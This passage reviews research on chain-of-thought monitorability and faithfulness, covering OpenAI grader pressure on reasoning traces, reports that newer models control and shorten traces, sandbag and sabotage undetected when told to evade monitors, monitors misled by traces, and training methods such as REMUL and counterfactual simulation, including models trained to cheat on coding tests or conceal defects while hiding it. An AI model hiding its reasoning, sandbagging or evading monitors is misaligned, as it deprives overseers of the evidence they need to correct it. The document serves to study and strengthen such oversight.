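The evidence is much weaker for rare omissions. Redwood Research describes a hypothetical case in which a model mentions a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader lowers the reward only in those cases. The model could learn to stop mentioning the goal and otherwise write the same traces. Its monitorability score might not change, because the score comes from tests of other behaviour.

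For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the faulty grader handled 1.5% of attempts, so in Redwood's scenario only 15 attempts in a million would push the model towards silence (the review gives a figure ten times higher, which looks like a slip). If the training run involved ten trillion tokens, as Redwood loosely supposes, and those attempts were of average length, they would still contain about 150 million tokens. That could be more pressure than most academic experiments apply in total.

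Comparing graders can't rule this out either. Two graders that both lack access to the trace may disagree 3% of the time just because their instructions are worded differently, which would hide a 1% effect of seeing the trace. Redwood suggests that OpenAI publish a more informative number:

average difference in reward with and without the trace / standard deviation of the reward

The reviewer uses a similar ratio to estimate the pressure on the trace. If the trace accounts for one ten-thousandth of the variation in reward, then 10 million attempts should change the traces about as much as 1,000 attempts in which the trace determined the whole reward. This assumes that small pressures add up in proportion, as the simplest theory of reinforcement learning predicts, but that may not hold in a real run.

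Redwood estimates a chance of perhaps 3% that training suppressed mentions of misaligned goals or other concerning things. Even if it did, the trace would probably show it if the model tried to do something harmful, because planning a harmful action is different from mentioning a goal in passing. The main loss would be early evidence of a problem with the model. Later models trained on its output might also learn not to mention such things.

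OpenAI could test this more directly by taking a model that occasionally confesses to something, penalising the confession at a realistic rate, and counting how many attempts it takes for the confessions to stop. Redwood asks for experiments of this kind. Until someone runs them, "no clear loss of monitorability" is a fair description of the average trace, but we can infer little from it about the rare traces that an auditor would most want to read.

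Readers' confidence in the evidence also depends on how much they trust OpenAI. The company added answers to Redwood's most important questions before publishing, but the scale of its training remains a commercial secret. The reviewer says the case would not convince someone who suspected OpenAI of selecting favourable results. He also thinks spillover, or training on the output of earlier models, may well have affected monitorability more than this small amount of accidental grading. Developers who only hide traces from graders could therefore miss the larger problem.

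### Traces have since become harder to monitor

In March 2026, OpenAI described its models' limited control over their own reasoning traces as reassuring, because a model that can't easily change how it reasons in a trace should find it hard to hide its intentions there. Six months later, its new flagship model was much better at controlling its traces.

Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports OpenAI's results for reasoning traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens. When told to modify its reasoning, GPT-6 Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. When Astra was told that someone was monitoring its trace, it sometimes wrote far less. Some of its successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning.

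OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is also less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its trace. When told to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected. The system card calls the fall in monitorability "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

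These results mostly show what Astra can do when instructed to hide. OpenAI found no sign of messages concealed in ordinary-looking text, and says that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. But when traces become less informative, a developer that relies on them has less evidence for such claims.

It isn't clear how much of the change, if any, comes from rewards on answers. Press reports said that Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes information through the same layers several times before it writes a token and so can do more computation that doesn't appear in its written reasoning. The experts quoted by Fortune (2026) were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, called for an industry-wide standard on monitorability. Korbak and colleagues had asked developers in 2025 to consider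 how their design choices affect monitorability.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examines several possible causes using two indirect measures, which are how well a model performs without a reasoning trace and how well it can control its trace. Better text prediction during pretraining and some architectural changes improve reasoning without a trace, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase control. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but expects models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

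This is compatible with OpenAI's 2025 result from two large training runs, which seems more hopeful. A model can gain the ability to control its traces without using it, and may then start using it when a later reward makes that worthwhile. Some evidence also suggests that developers can reverse the damage. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) reports that an extra stage of training made traces more informative again in three deliberately damaged models.

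OpenAI now evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). These evaluations have not stopped the trend so far. GPT-6.2 Astra evades trace monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests, according to OpenAI's system card for the model, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* by the blogger thezvi.

A monitor can also do worse with the trace than without it. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full trace. One possible explanation is that the monitor accepted plausible reasons for the actions given in the trace. Another is that closely related models share blind spots,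 a risk the Institute raises.

The published figures don't show which is right, because OpenAI's system card gives neither the number of records nor a reason for the drop. A monitor from another company would have been a useful comparison, but OpenAI had temporarily asked the Institute to process full traces only with OpenAI's own models. The Institute said this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. In other studies, traces have helped monitors catch problems that the actions alone did not reveal, so they are still worth reading. But this result is a good reason to have one monitor judge the actions before it sees the model's explanation for them.

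## Rewarding reasoning that other models can continue

*Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, by Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues, provides the best evidence that readability and faithfulness can improve together. Their method, REMUL (Reasoning Execution by Multiple Listeners), rewards a model when other models can continue its reasoning from partway through and reach the same answer. They expected that reasoning other models can follow would also be more faithful.

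### How REMUL works

The model in training is called the speaker, and for each question the procedure is:

1. The speaker writes a trace and gives an answer, a.
2. The researchers cut the trace after 25%, 50% and 75% of its lines.
3. Three listener models receive the question and each shortened trace, continue the reasoning, and answer.
4. The speaker earns a point for every listener answer that matches its own.

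Write aᵢⱼ for the answer that listener i gives after cut j. The reward is:

r_match = Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[aᵢⱼ = a]

The term in brackets is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, so the maximum is 9. Suppose the speaker answers 30 cm to the triangle problem. If all three listeners reach 30 from the longest piece of the trace, two from the middle one and none from the shortest, the speaker scores 5. The score doesn't depend on the correct answer, so a wrong answer that every listener reproduces from every piece still scores 9.

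The speakers were Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-reasoning-plus. The listeners were those two models and Ministral-3-14B-Reasoning, which is about the same size. Training used 1,250 fairly short reasoning questions.

The listener reward lowered accuracy, so REMUL adds a second stage, which fine-tunes the speaker on correct answers. The loss counts only the positions A of the answer tokens:

loss = −Σ_{i∈A} log p(yᵢ | x, y_{<i})

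Here x is the question and y_{<i} is everything the model has written before token i, including the trace. The trace's tokens don't contribute to the loss.

### Small gains on several measures

Sivakumaran and colleagues tested the models on four harder sets of logic and deduction questions. These are the average changes from the original models, in percentage points:

| Training | Qwen3-14B accuracy | Qwen3-14B mentions hint | Phi-4 accuracy | Phi-4 mentions hint |
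|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listener reward only | −3.2 | +4.1 | −2.2 | +3.7 |
| Correctness reward only | +2.8 | −2.3 | +3.1 | −1.4 |
| Both in one reward | −1.5 | −2.2 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| REMUL (both stages) | +1.8 | +2.5 | +1.5 | +2.5 |

Across the two models, rewarding correctness alone raised accuracy by 2.9 points and lowered hint acknowledgement by 1.8. REMUL improved both. The other measures, which the researchers report for Qwen3-14B, follow the same pattern:

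| Training | Readability (out of 100) | Truncation AOC | Inserted-mistake AOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 93.2 | 0.429 | 0.697 |
| Listener reward only | 94.7 | 0.483 | 0.739 |
| Correctness reward only | 91.1 | 0.389 | 0.680 |
| REMUL | 94.1 | 0.462 | 0.728 |

These gains are small, and some are based on very few cases. The hint score covers only answers that changed when the hint was added. On BIG-Bench Extra Hard, the original Qwen model mentioned the hint in about 34 of 60 such answers, and the model trained on the listener reward alone did so in about 34 of 55. Its score rose by five points because fewer of its answers changed, while the number that mentioned the hint stayed about the same. REMUL's figure was about 35 of 59.

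ZebraLogicBench, a set of logic-grid puzzles, is more informative because it had over 1,200 changed answers. REMUL raised the score on it from 67.3% to 70.1%, but the sampling error on such a difference is nearly two points. REMUL also beat the original model in all eight comparisons, which is better evidence of an effect, although these comparisons involve only two trained models.

The choice of listeners also seems to matter. When the researchers used three copies of Qwen3-14B instead of three different models, accuracy barely changed, but acknowledgement on ZebraLogicBench fell from 70.1% to 68.0%. With a single listener picked at random, accuracy fell below that of the original model. Using different models as listeners may stop the speaker from relying on habits that only its own family of models can follow.

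### Why one combined reward did poorly

The researchers first tried to fix the loss of accuracy by adding correctness to the listener reward:

r = r_match + 3 × 1[a = correct answer]

When the researchers trained on correctness or agreement alone, the one they rewarded rose, but when they trained on the sum of the two, agreement rose more slowly and correctness stalled. They conclude that the two signals conflict.

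The weights probably contributed. A wrong answer that all the listeners reproduce earns 9, while a right answer that four of them reproduce earns 7. If the listeners tend to add 5 and 12 to get the triangle's third side, the speaker could write a trace clear enough to correct them, but making the same mistake may be an easier way to earn points. This could also explain why the listener reward alone lowered accuracy. A heavier weight on correctness might have worked better, so the result is stronger evidence against these weights than against combining rewards in general.

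*Beyond Correctness* (2026) instead bases the reward on the correct answer. It cuts the trace at a random point between 30% and 90% of the way through and rewards the model if another model can continue from there to the correct answer. The model therefore gets no reward when both models make the same mistake. It also gets none for a clear account of how it reached a wrong answer, though an auditor would want to read one.

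REMUL's second stage recovered about five points of Qwen's accuracy but lost 1.5 of the 4.1 points gained in acknowledgement. It could also weaken the link between the trace and the answer. If a trace leads to 34 but the training answer is 30, the model lowers its loss by writing 30 anyway. Both AOC scores fell slightly between the stages, though higher accuracy alone would lower them. It would be useful to know how often the final model's answer contradicts its trace.

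Nor does leaving the trace out of the loss fully protect it from spillover.

### Why the faithfulness scores rose

The listeners show what other models do with a trace, but not how the speaker produced it, so the equal-text argument applies to this reward too. REMUL can improve faithfulness only indirectly, if traces that are easy to continue also tend to be faithful.

That tendency could easily fail, because the listeners see the prompt too. If the solution sheet is in the prompt, they can copy 30 from it just as the speaker did, and the speaker gets the full reward without mentioning the sheet. Any shortcut that every model tends to take would raise the reward. Hiding the sheet from the listeners would only partly help, since the Pythagoras derivation would still lead them to 30.

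The scores may have improved because REMUL made the reasoning more direct. Phrases such as "wait" and "hold on" became less frequent on all four benchmarks, and traces became about 5% shorter on three of them. A listener can more easily continue a trace when the model states what it is relying on and sticks to it. A model that does this may also be more likely to mention a hint, even though REMUL never rewarded it for doing so.

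The model may instead have become more deferential. The hint in this test is a user's correct opinion, and the researchers looked for phrases such as "you're right", "I agree" and "hint". A model that agrees with users more readily would use these phrases more often. In a separate test, REMUL raised the share of answers Qwen changed to match a user's suggestion from 38.6% to 41.8%.

Keyword counts are also a lenient measure for this kind of hint. In Young's comparison, the acceptance rate for professor hints was over 40 points higher with a phrase search than with Claude Sonnet 4 as judge. REMUL's gain of 2.5 points is much smaller than that difference, so it might grow or disappear with a stricter judge.

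The AOC scores have a different weakness. They are based on accuracy, so a model that gets more questions wrong tends to score higher. This could explain part of the gain from the listener reward alone, but not REMUL's gain, because REMUL also made the model more accurate.

The original Qwen model's scores on BIG-Bench Extra Hard are also odd. Its truncation AOC of 0.580 implies an average accuracy of 42% across the cuts, yet its ordinary accuracy was 31.3%. Either the model did better when forced to answer early, or the two tests scored its answers differently. The comparison between training methods may still hold, but the absolute values are hard to interpret.

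### Early clues and late dependence

REMUL rewards the speaker when listeners can recover its answer from the first quarter of the trace. The truncation test, however, treats an answer that is available early as a sign that the rest of the trace was unnecessary. It seems strange that training on this reward should improve results on that test.

The two are compatible because listeners may keep reasoning, while the truncation test makes the model answer at once. Consider this opening for the triangle problem:

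> The two given sides meet at the right angle, so I need Pythagoras for the third side. Then I'll add all three.

A competent listener can finish from here and get 30, but a model that has to answer immediately may not, because the arithmetic hasn't been done yet. A trace can therefore make the method clear early while the answer still depends on later steps.

But the speaker could earn the same reward by opening with "The answer is 30" and then justifying it. Cutting a trace by its number of lines doesn't remove an answer stated near the top. The higher truncation scores suggest that REMUL's speakers mostly didn't do this, although the score fell slightly on one benchmark, a set of murder mysteries.

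Roytburg and colleagues guard against this problem when they measure how well weaker models can continue a trace. They repeat the measurement using only the part of the trace before the correct answer first appears, and the models' ranking stays much the same. They also score how evenly the useful information is spread, so a trace that reveals everything in its first step scores low. A developer could add similar checks to REMUL, though a derivation written to fit a copied answer could still pass them.

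### Training with a weaker partner

In *Tandem Training for Language Models*, West, Anderson and colleagues (2025) let the second model write part of the solution. They call reasoning intelligible to a weaker model if that model can take over at random points without causing failure. During training, a strong "senior" model and a fixed, weaker "junior" take turns writing, and the senior learns from the joint attempts that succeed. In one experiment, the senior marked its calculations with special brackets that the junior didn't use. Within 20 training updates, the share of its solutions with these brackets fell from 99% to zero, while its accuracy stayed above the junior's.

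Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, applied the idea to competition maths. Their example of what to avoid is GPT-6 Astra, which planned its moves in some puzzle games in an algebraic shorthand it had invented. They started the senior and the junior as copies of Qwen3-4B and tossed a coin at every word to decide which would write next. They trained only the senior, with a reward that depended only on the final answer.

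Working alone, the senior did about as well as a model with ordinary training. When the senior and junior took turns writing reasoning steps, the senior kept 99.8% of its solo score, compared with 94.3% for the ordinary model. Directly penalising the senior for drifting from the junior didn't give the same combination of accuracy and compatibility, which suggests that working with a partner does more than keep the wording familiar.

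Jiao and colleagues warn that a successful handoff doesn't prove that the junior model understood the senior's reasoning, because the junior may have corrected the senior's errors or solved part of the problem by itself. The same caution applies to REMUL's listeners, which are about as capable as the speaker and can often answer without its help.

Being able to continue a trace is also different from being able to check it. In maths, Roytburg and colleagues found that weak judges generally assessed traces more accurately when weak models could continue them. On graduate-level science questions, no such link remained after they allowed for length, probably because the judges didn't know the facts they needed to check.

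A trace can lead other models to agree on the wrong answer. In *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) gave five models the same reasoning about medical calculations, after removing any explicit answer. Agreement between the models rose from 25% to as much as 66%, but they sometimes agreed on wrong answers. Fifteen computing and healthcare researchers also tended to prefer the traces that produced more agreement, though the study compared only four sources of traces.

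Pal and colleagues then trained a small DeepSeek model for correctness alone. Agreement among models that read its traces rose from 11% to 39%, but those models' accuracy stayed at about 30%. So a reward for agreement may make a trace more persuasive without making it more accurate. Training on human approval has a similar problem.

### What happens when the hint test is the reward

Sivakumaran and colleagues also trained models directly on hint acknowledgement to see how high the score could go. On BIG-Bench Extra Hard, Qwen's acknowledgement rate rose from 56.7% to 71.2%, while its accuracy fell from 31.3% to 26.1%. Across the four benchmarks, acknowledgement rose by 12.6, five times REMUL's gain, and accuracy fell by 4.9 points.

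Both AOC scores fell on every benchmark, even though lower accuracy should have raised them. The model mentioned hints more often but seemed to depend less on the rest of its reasoning. It also changed its answer after a hint more often on three of the four benchmarks. On the murder mysteries, it changed 169 of 250 answers, compared with 144 for the original model.

The result supports Zaman and Srivastava's argument that mentions of hints can be a misleading guide to faithfulness. On the hint test alone, this model would have seemed the most faithful, well ahead of REMUL. Developers therefore need to keep some faithfulness tests out of training. REMUL's results are more credible because neither of its training stages used the hint test or the AOC scores.

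A system can even get a perfect hint score without any change to the model. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) proves that its wrapper, a procedure built around an existing model, scores exactly 1. The proof assumes that the model always gives the same response to the same prompt and that a second model correctly judges whether an explanation credits the hint.

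A system can get a perfect score because the test counts only answers that the hint changed. If the system deletes the hint whenever the explanation doesn't cite it as a reason, then answers again, the cases that would have failed are no longer counted. Users benefit because an undisclosed hint no longer decides the answer. But the model's own traces disclose no more than before, and they may still omit any influence that the system isn't designed to remove.

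## Training for faithfulness directly

Some training methods change the prompt, the trace or the internal route from prompt to answer, then score the model on what it does. This score can distinguish two models that write identical text. In an early example, Ferreira and colleagues gave their reward model the counterfactual result. Newer methods base the whole training signal on such changes.

Suppose the triangle model copies 30 from the sheet without saying so. Training could get it to mention the sheet or to stop using it. Either change would remove the mismatch between trace and behaviour, so either could raise a faithfulness score. Pres and colleagues call the first kind of goal self-description, which moves a model's descriptions towards its behaviour, and the second self-alignment, which moves its behaviour towards its descriptions.

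### Counterfactual Simulation Training

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward a trace if it helps another model predict what the trained model would answer to an altered prompt. In the main version, the alteration removes a cue:

1. Add a cue to a two-option question, such as a professor's opinion or a fake answer key, and keep a copy without the cue.
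2. Have the model answer both versions.
3. Show a second model, the simulator, the cued question with its trace and answer, and ask what the first model would answer without the cue.
4. If the prediction is wrong, have an untrained copy of the model rewrite the trace to state the cue's influence. Try up to ten times, until the simulator gets it right.
5. Train the model towards traces that led to right predictions and away from those that led to wrong ones.
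6. Repeat for up to six rounds.

Write x for the cued question, t for its trace and y for its answer. If x′ is the question without the cue, y′ the model's answer to it and g the simulator, the score is:

F = 1 if g(x, t, y, x′) = y′, and 0 otherwise

In the triangle case, the Pythagoras trace would lead the simulator to predict that the model would answer 30 without the sheet. The model actually answers 34, so the trace scores 0. If the model instead writes "I got 34, but I'm going with the sheet", the trace scores 1. The same confession would score 0 if it came from a model that can use the theorem, because that model would still answer 30 without the sheet.

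The loss for each question combines a good example and a bad one, each consisting of a trace and its answer:

loss = −R × log p(good) − 0.4 × R × log(1 − p(bad))

The weight R is 5 when reading the trace changed whether the simulator's prediction was correct, so those examples count more than ones where the simulator could have done as well from the answer alone.

Hase and Potts trained gpt-oss-120b and three Qwen3 models, usually on 1,000 questions per dataset. They measured how well the simulator detected the cue's influence:

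G-mean = √(recall × specificity)

Recall is the share of cue-driven answers that the simulator flags, and specificity is the share of other answers that it does not flag. A simulator that never flags an answer has perfect specificity but zero recall, so it scores zero.

G-mean for gpt-oss-120b rose by 31 to 48 points across four datasets. On SNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, recall rose from 12% to 87% with false alarms below 3%. Those rates imply a G-mean gain of more than 48 points, so they may come from a different set of runs. A simulator that saw only the answers did about as well after training as before, so the improvement came from the traces.

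Asking for faithful reasoning worked less well than training for it. Of four prompts tried on the largest Qwen3 model, the best one described the simulation test and raised G-mean by 11 points, while training raised it by 36. The gain from prompting suggests the model can partly tell what swayed its answer but doesn't usually write it down. Giving gpt-oss-120b more reasoning effort made little difference.

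Rewriting traces also beat ordinary reinforcement learning on the same score. It reached a G-mean of 78% in two hours, while reinforcement learning took more than ten. On cues absent from training, rewriting reached 81% and reinforcement learning levelled off at about 67%. Reinforcement learning lengthened the average trace from 137 words to 187, but rewriting shortened it slightly to 133, so traces can become more faithful without getting longer.

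Training usually lowered accuracy by 1 or 2 points. Hase and Potts suspect that adding a reward for correctness would remove this loss, though they didn't try it. In another test, accuracy on unfamiliar science and engineering questions fell only from 90.2% to 90.1%.

They did not measure plausibility or readability, but one of their examples suggests that plausibility may suffer. The model is asked how the Sun's pull on Mars would change if the Sun were twice as massive, and a planted note marks "four times as much" as correct. Before training, the model asserts that answer without explanation. After training, it works out that the pull would double, remarks that the note seems wrong, and follows the note anyway. A person comparing the two responses would probably prefer the first, although an auditor would learn much more from the second.

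### What the simulator rewards

Training with a simulator can reward predictable behaviour instead of accurate description. For example, a model that answered A to every question would be easy to simulate, whatever its traces contained. Hase and Potts guard against this by comparing the simulator with one that is given only the answer. This comparison matters most in a broader version of their training.

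In that version, a language model writes the altered questions, for example by changing "most" to "least" or asking about a mixture of gases instead of minerals. The researchers kept questions on which the simulator and the trained model disagreed about the right answer, so the simulator couldn't succeed just by solving the question. The simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, the trace's contribution grew, from 1.5 points to 2.4 and from 1.5 to 3. On the other two, the model's answers had become easier to predict without the trace. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, there was no gain.

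So the objection is right about two of these four results. Hase and Potts reply that more consistent answers are still a benefit, which is fair, but consistency is a different benefit from faithfulness.

The weighting creates a related problem in the version with cues. A trace can improve on the answer-only prediction mainly when the cue changed the answer, so giving those examples extra weight trains the model to be influenced by cues as well as to include that influence in its traces. Hase and Potts acknowledge this and report that a weight of 5 keeps the rate of influence roughly constant in large models, while a lower weight can reduce influence and still improve detection. The lower weight seems better for most uses.

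It is also unclear how well the new traces describe the process. In many of them, the model argues for the answer it would have given without the cue, then says it will defer. In the original trace for one legal question, the model read the law in a way that supported the professor's answer. After training, it reads the law the other way, then defers to him. If the professor's opinion originally affected how the model weighed the arguments, the new trace misdescribes that original process. Training may have changed the process to match the new trace, but a correct prediction can't confirm this. The method directly measures whether a trace discloses a cue's effect, which is close to faithfulness and often all that an auditor needs.

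### Cues that training left out

Tests of this kind cover only the changes someone thought to make, so it matters whether candour spreads to other cues and subjects. Hase and Potts trained the smaller gpt-oss-20b on MMLU questions with cues, then tested it on other subjects:

| Test questions | G-mean before | G-mean after |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 51.0% | 79.1% |
| School science | 54.7% | 89.8% |
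| Everyday ethics | 35.8% | 63.6% |
| Medical exams | 24.7% | 71.8% |

They also left six cues out of training. The largest Qwen3 model rose from 35% to 70% on these cues and the smallest from 35% to 61%, so the larger model seems to have generalized better.

The training worked much less well for cues against an option, such as a comment marking it "INCORRECT". G-mean rose only from 53% to 57% for these cues, compared with 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an option. The model fitted its training examples perfectly, including those with cues against an option, but failed to apply what it had learned from them to new questions. Learning to report whatever changed its answer should have helped with both kinds of cue, so the model may have learned something narrower, such as reporting suggestions that it followed.

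Hase and Potts also saw no transfer between training on cues and training on the broader altered questions. In another experiment, they put the cue only in the altered question, so the model had to guess which cue to discuss. A trace cannot cover every change that someone might make to its prompt. Hase and Potts acknowledge that wide coverage may require varied training data, and that their artificial cues represent realistic threats poorly.

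### Teaching models to admit using cues

In 2025, Turpin and colleagues developed a simpler method called verbalisation fine-tuning. As Hase and Potts describe it, a judge checks reasoning traces from cases where a cue changed the model's answer. If a trace doesn't mention the cue's influence, a language model rewrites it to include that. The developers then fine-tune the original model on the resulting traces.

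Verbalisation fine-tuning trains a model to disclose cues, which is narrower than training it to be faithful. It also gives the model less information than simulation training, which uses misleading traces as examples of what to avoid. On MMLU with gpt-oss-120b, verbalisation fine-tuning raised G-mean by 5 points, while simulation training raised it by 27. Simulation training detected more cue-driven answers and produced fewer false alarms.

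The developers of the winning method made this comparison using their own score. Turpin and colleagues designed their method to make models admit to reward hacking, so its performance in tests with professors' opinions and fake answer keys may not reflect how well it does that.

### Blocking the route from prompt to answer

Jia and colleagues leave the reward alone and change how the model learns from it. When a transformer writes an answer, it can draw on the prompt directly as well as on the trace, so an answer copied from a hint can bypass the trace. They tried four ways of weakening this direct route during training updates:

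- The update mask stops the answer from drawing on the prompt while the training software calculates the update.
- The gradient mask leaves that connection working but prevents the update from strengthening it.
- The CoT gradient lets only the positions in the trace contribute directly to changes in the model's parameters.
- FACT distorts the model's internal representation of the prompt and trains the model to cope with the distortion.

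None of these methods needs a simulator or a judge, because the model writes its attempts and earns its reward as usual. Each experiment compared the method with the same reinforcement learning without the change.

In the first experiment, Gemma3-1B received arithmetic problems, each with a professor's guess that was right 75% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to follow the guess, which gives about 75% accuracy without any arithmetic, but its reasoning traces seldom contained the guessed number. All four methods made the number appear there much more often. The CoT gradient also substantially improved accuracy when the guess was wrong.

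Counting traces that contain the number is a weak test, because any trace that states its answer passes when that answer matches the guess. Jia and colleagues therefore changed the number in either the prompt or the trace and compared the effects on the answer. The prompt had more influence after ordinary training, but after training with either mask or the CoT gradient, the trace had about as much influence as the prompt, or more. This is decent evidence that the answers came to depend on the traces.

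A second experiment trained Gemma3 models with 4 and 12 billion parameters to repair faulty programs, rewarding them for passing visible tests. With every method, the models learned to write a table of the expected test answers instead of fixing the program. The 4-billion-parameter model passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. After ordinary training, the reasoning trace almost never showed this trick. It did so much more often with every other method except the gradient mask, and an AI judge's ratings followed the same pattern. This has limited value for a monitor, though, because the table is also visible in the final program.

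The third experiment is the best test of whether the effect generalises. Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition maths without hints, then added wrong hints at test time. The CoT gradient matched ordinary training on accuracy, and both models followed wrong hints about equally often. But the model openly acknowledged the hints less often as ordinary training went on, while the rate held steady with the CoT gradient. The two masks needed too much computation to use at this scale.

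Even if training completely blocked the direct route, the triangle model could still copy 30 from the sheet into its trace, call it "a standard result", and take its answer from there. That trace would predict the answer, the prompt would add nothing to the prediction, and editing the trace would change the answer. The trace would therefore meet all three of Jia and colleagues' requirements for faithfulness without mentioning the sheet. The training targets the answer's dependence on the trace, which is only part of faithfulness.

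Jia and colleagues call their measures diagnostics and don't claim to measure faithfulness fully. They checked these measures against hint acknowledgement on only two models, and one measure of necessity ranked the two in the wrong order. They say the training makes shortcuts more visible but does not always remove them. They did not ask people how convincing or readable the traces were. The closest result is that a separate model could predict the answer from the trace with more certainty, so the trace was informative to that model.

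### Explanations written after the answer

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, train the explanation a model gives once it has already answered. They insert one factor into a question and record whether the answer changes. The factor is either a single word or a user's opinion, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". They then show the model its new answer, ask for an explanation, and score it:

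reward = 1 if the explanation mentions the factor exactly when the factor changed the answer, and 0 otherwise

In one question, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model answers that he did it to be helpful. If Jordan "secretly" stays late, the model might answer that he wanted to take the credit. The explanation then has to mention "secretly" to earn the reward.

The factor changed the answer in half of the examples, so a model that always or never mentions it earns 0.5 on average. Cheah and colleagues report the correlation between influence and mention, which is 0 for both strategies and 1 for perfect disclosure. A model that mentioned the factor in 83% of the cases where it changed the answer and 17% of the others would have a correlation of 0.66.

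Before training, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B scored close to zero. Reinforcement learning raised their scores to 0.536 and 0.404 for inserted words, and to 0.664 and 0.607 for user opinions. The paper also reports 0.664 and 0.607 for a separate experiment, in which the models learned to answer yes or no when asked whether the factor had changed their answer, so one set may be a copying error.

That separate experiment served as a baseline. Models fine-tuned to detect a factor's influence still didn't mention it in their explanations, and often made a generic claim that the word hadn't affected their decision, so a model can apparently learn to recognise an influence without learning to report it.

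The disclosure training transferred to new datasets, with scores of up to 0.691, but much less well to new kinds of factor. After training only on inserted words, Llama scored 0.178 on user opinions, while Qwen showed no transfer. Training only on user opinions didn't transfer to inserted words for either model. Cheah and colleagues take Llama's result as a hint that it partly learned a general rule linking influence to disclosure, but they can't explain why this happened in only one case.

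Cheah and colleagues also checked for two ways a model could game the reward. It could copy large parts of the prompt, which would guarantee a mention of the factor, but copying did not increase noticeably. It could also write shorter explanations, which lowers the risk of mentioning the factor by mistake. Explanations did get shorter, especially when they left the factor out, and Cheah and colleagues acknowledge that this may omit context a reader needs. They did not measure plausibility, human preference or the change in task performance.

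Another weakness is that Cheah and colleagues labelled which factors mattered to the model before training and did not update these labels as the model changed. A factor that swayed the original model might no longer sway the trained one. The researchers accept that the scores may have risen partly because the model's answers drifted towards the old labels, and suggest recalculating the labels at every step.

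The reward also treats a factor as irrelevant unless it changes the answer. Suppose a model leans towards answer A and becomes more confident when it reads that the teacher agrees. An honest explanation might mention the teacher, but it would earn no reward. The method measures whether the model discloses a decisive factor in an explanation written too late to affect the answer.

### Training traces to predict the output

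In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues avoid choosing a cue at all. For each prompt, they sample several traces with their outputs and reward a trace when its own output is more probable after it than after the other traces. Write t for a trace and y for its output, with n samples in total:

reward for sample i = (1 / length of yᵢ) × log [ π(yᵢ | x, tᵢ) / average over k of π(yᵢ | x, tₖ) ]

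The average of this over samples estimates how much information the trace gives about the output beyond what the prompt gives. The calculation swaps traces between outputs, so it depends on more than one text.

In an invented case, the triangle problem has two traces, one leading to 30 and the other to 34. If the answer 30 has a probability of 0.9 after its own trace and 0.1 after the other, the average is 0.5 and the reward is log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59. If 30 has a probability of 0.9 after both traces, the reward is zero. So if the sheet makes the model answer 30 every time, the model gets no reward for mentioning the sheet.

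The reward also concentrates on the least informative traces, and a constraint limits how much the output that follows a given trace can change. Without the constraint, a model could raise its reward by learning a private code between traces and outputs.

Anwar and colleagues first tested whether this could repair damaged models. A Qwen2.5-7B model had learned to cheat on coding tests while hiding it from a monitor, and GPT-OSS-120B had learned from synthetic documents to conceal product defects from customers:

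| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Coding: attempts that cheat | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Coding: correct programs | 11.2% | 48.6% |
| Coding: cheating detected from the trace | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Coding: false alarms | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| Customer service: responses that deny a defect | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| Customer service: denials detected from the trace | 39.5% | 93.1% |

Without the constraint, the monitor detected 54.5% of the coding cheats, but its false alarms rose to 20.1% and only 20.7% of programs were correct.

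Anwar and colleagues distinguish revelation, where a model keeps its behaviour and exposes it, from replacement, where it changes both its reasoning and its behaviour. Both seem to have happened here. The drop in cheating is replacement, and the better detection of the remaining cheating is consistent with revelation. Replacement is good when the old behaviour was bad, but it means training can raise the reward by changing what the model does.

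A third model had learned to write shorter traces. On difficult science questions, an AI judge's rating of its traces had fallen from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The extra training recovered 56% of that loss (less than 0.2 points) and kept 80% of the reduction in length. Task performance stayed about the same or improved on two other benchmarks. The rating combines readability with coverage, so here a method aimed at informative traces also improved a score that depends partly on legibility. Anwar and colleagues did not measure plausibility in these experiments.

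The method also helped undamaged models. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, one monitor's balanced accuracy at predicting unsafe responses from partial traces rose from 63.8% to 74.6%. The gains on two similar benchmarks were smaller.

The evidence that answers came to depend more on the traces is weaker. On ethical questions with a biasing cue, the share of traces containing at least one step that changed the probability of the final answer rose from 24% to 32%, but the confidence intervals for the two figures overlap. The traces also more than doubled in length, and the share of all steps that had this effect fell from 8.6% to 5.9%.

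Anwar and colleagues say that monitorability is weaker than complete faithfulness, and that they want a usable signal of what the model will do. With their reward, the model has no particular monitor to learn to evade, which partly addresses the worry about gaming. After adjusting for length, they also found no meaningful increase in the model's ability to control its traces on the science questions. But the model can still earn the reward with a trace that states the answer early and hides the reason for it.

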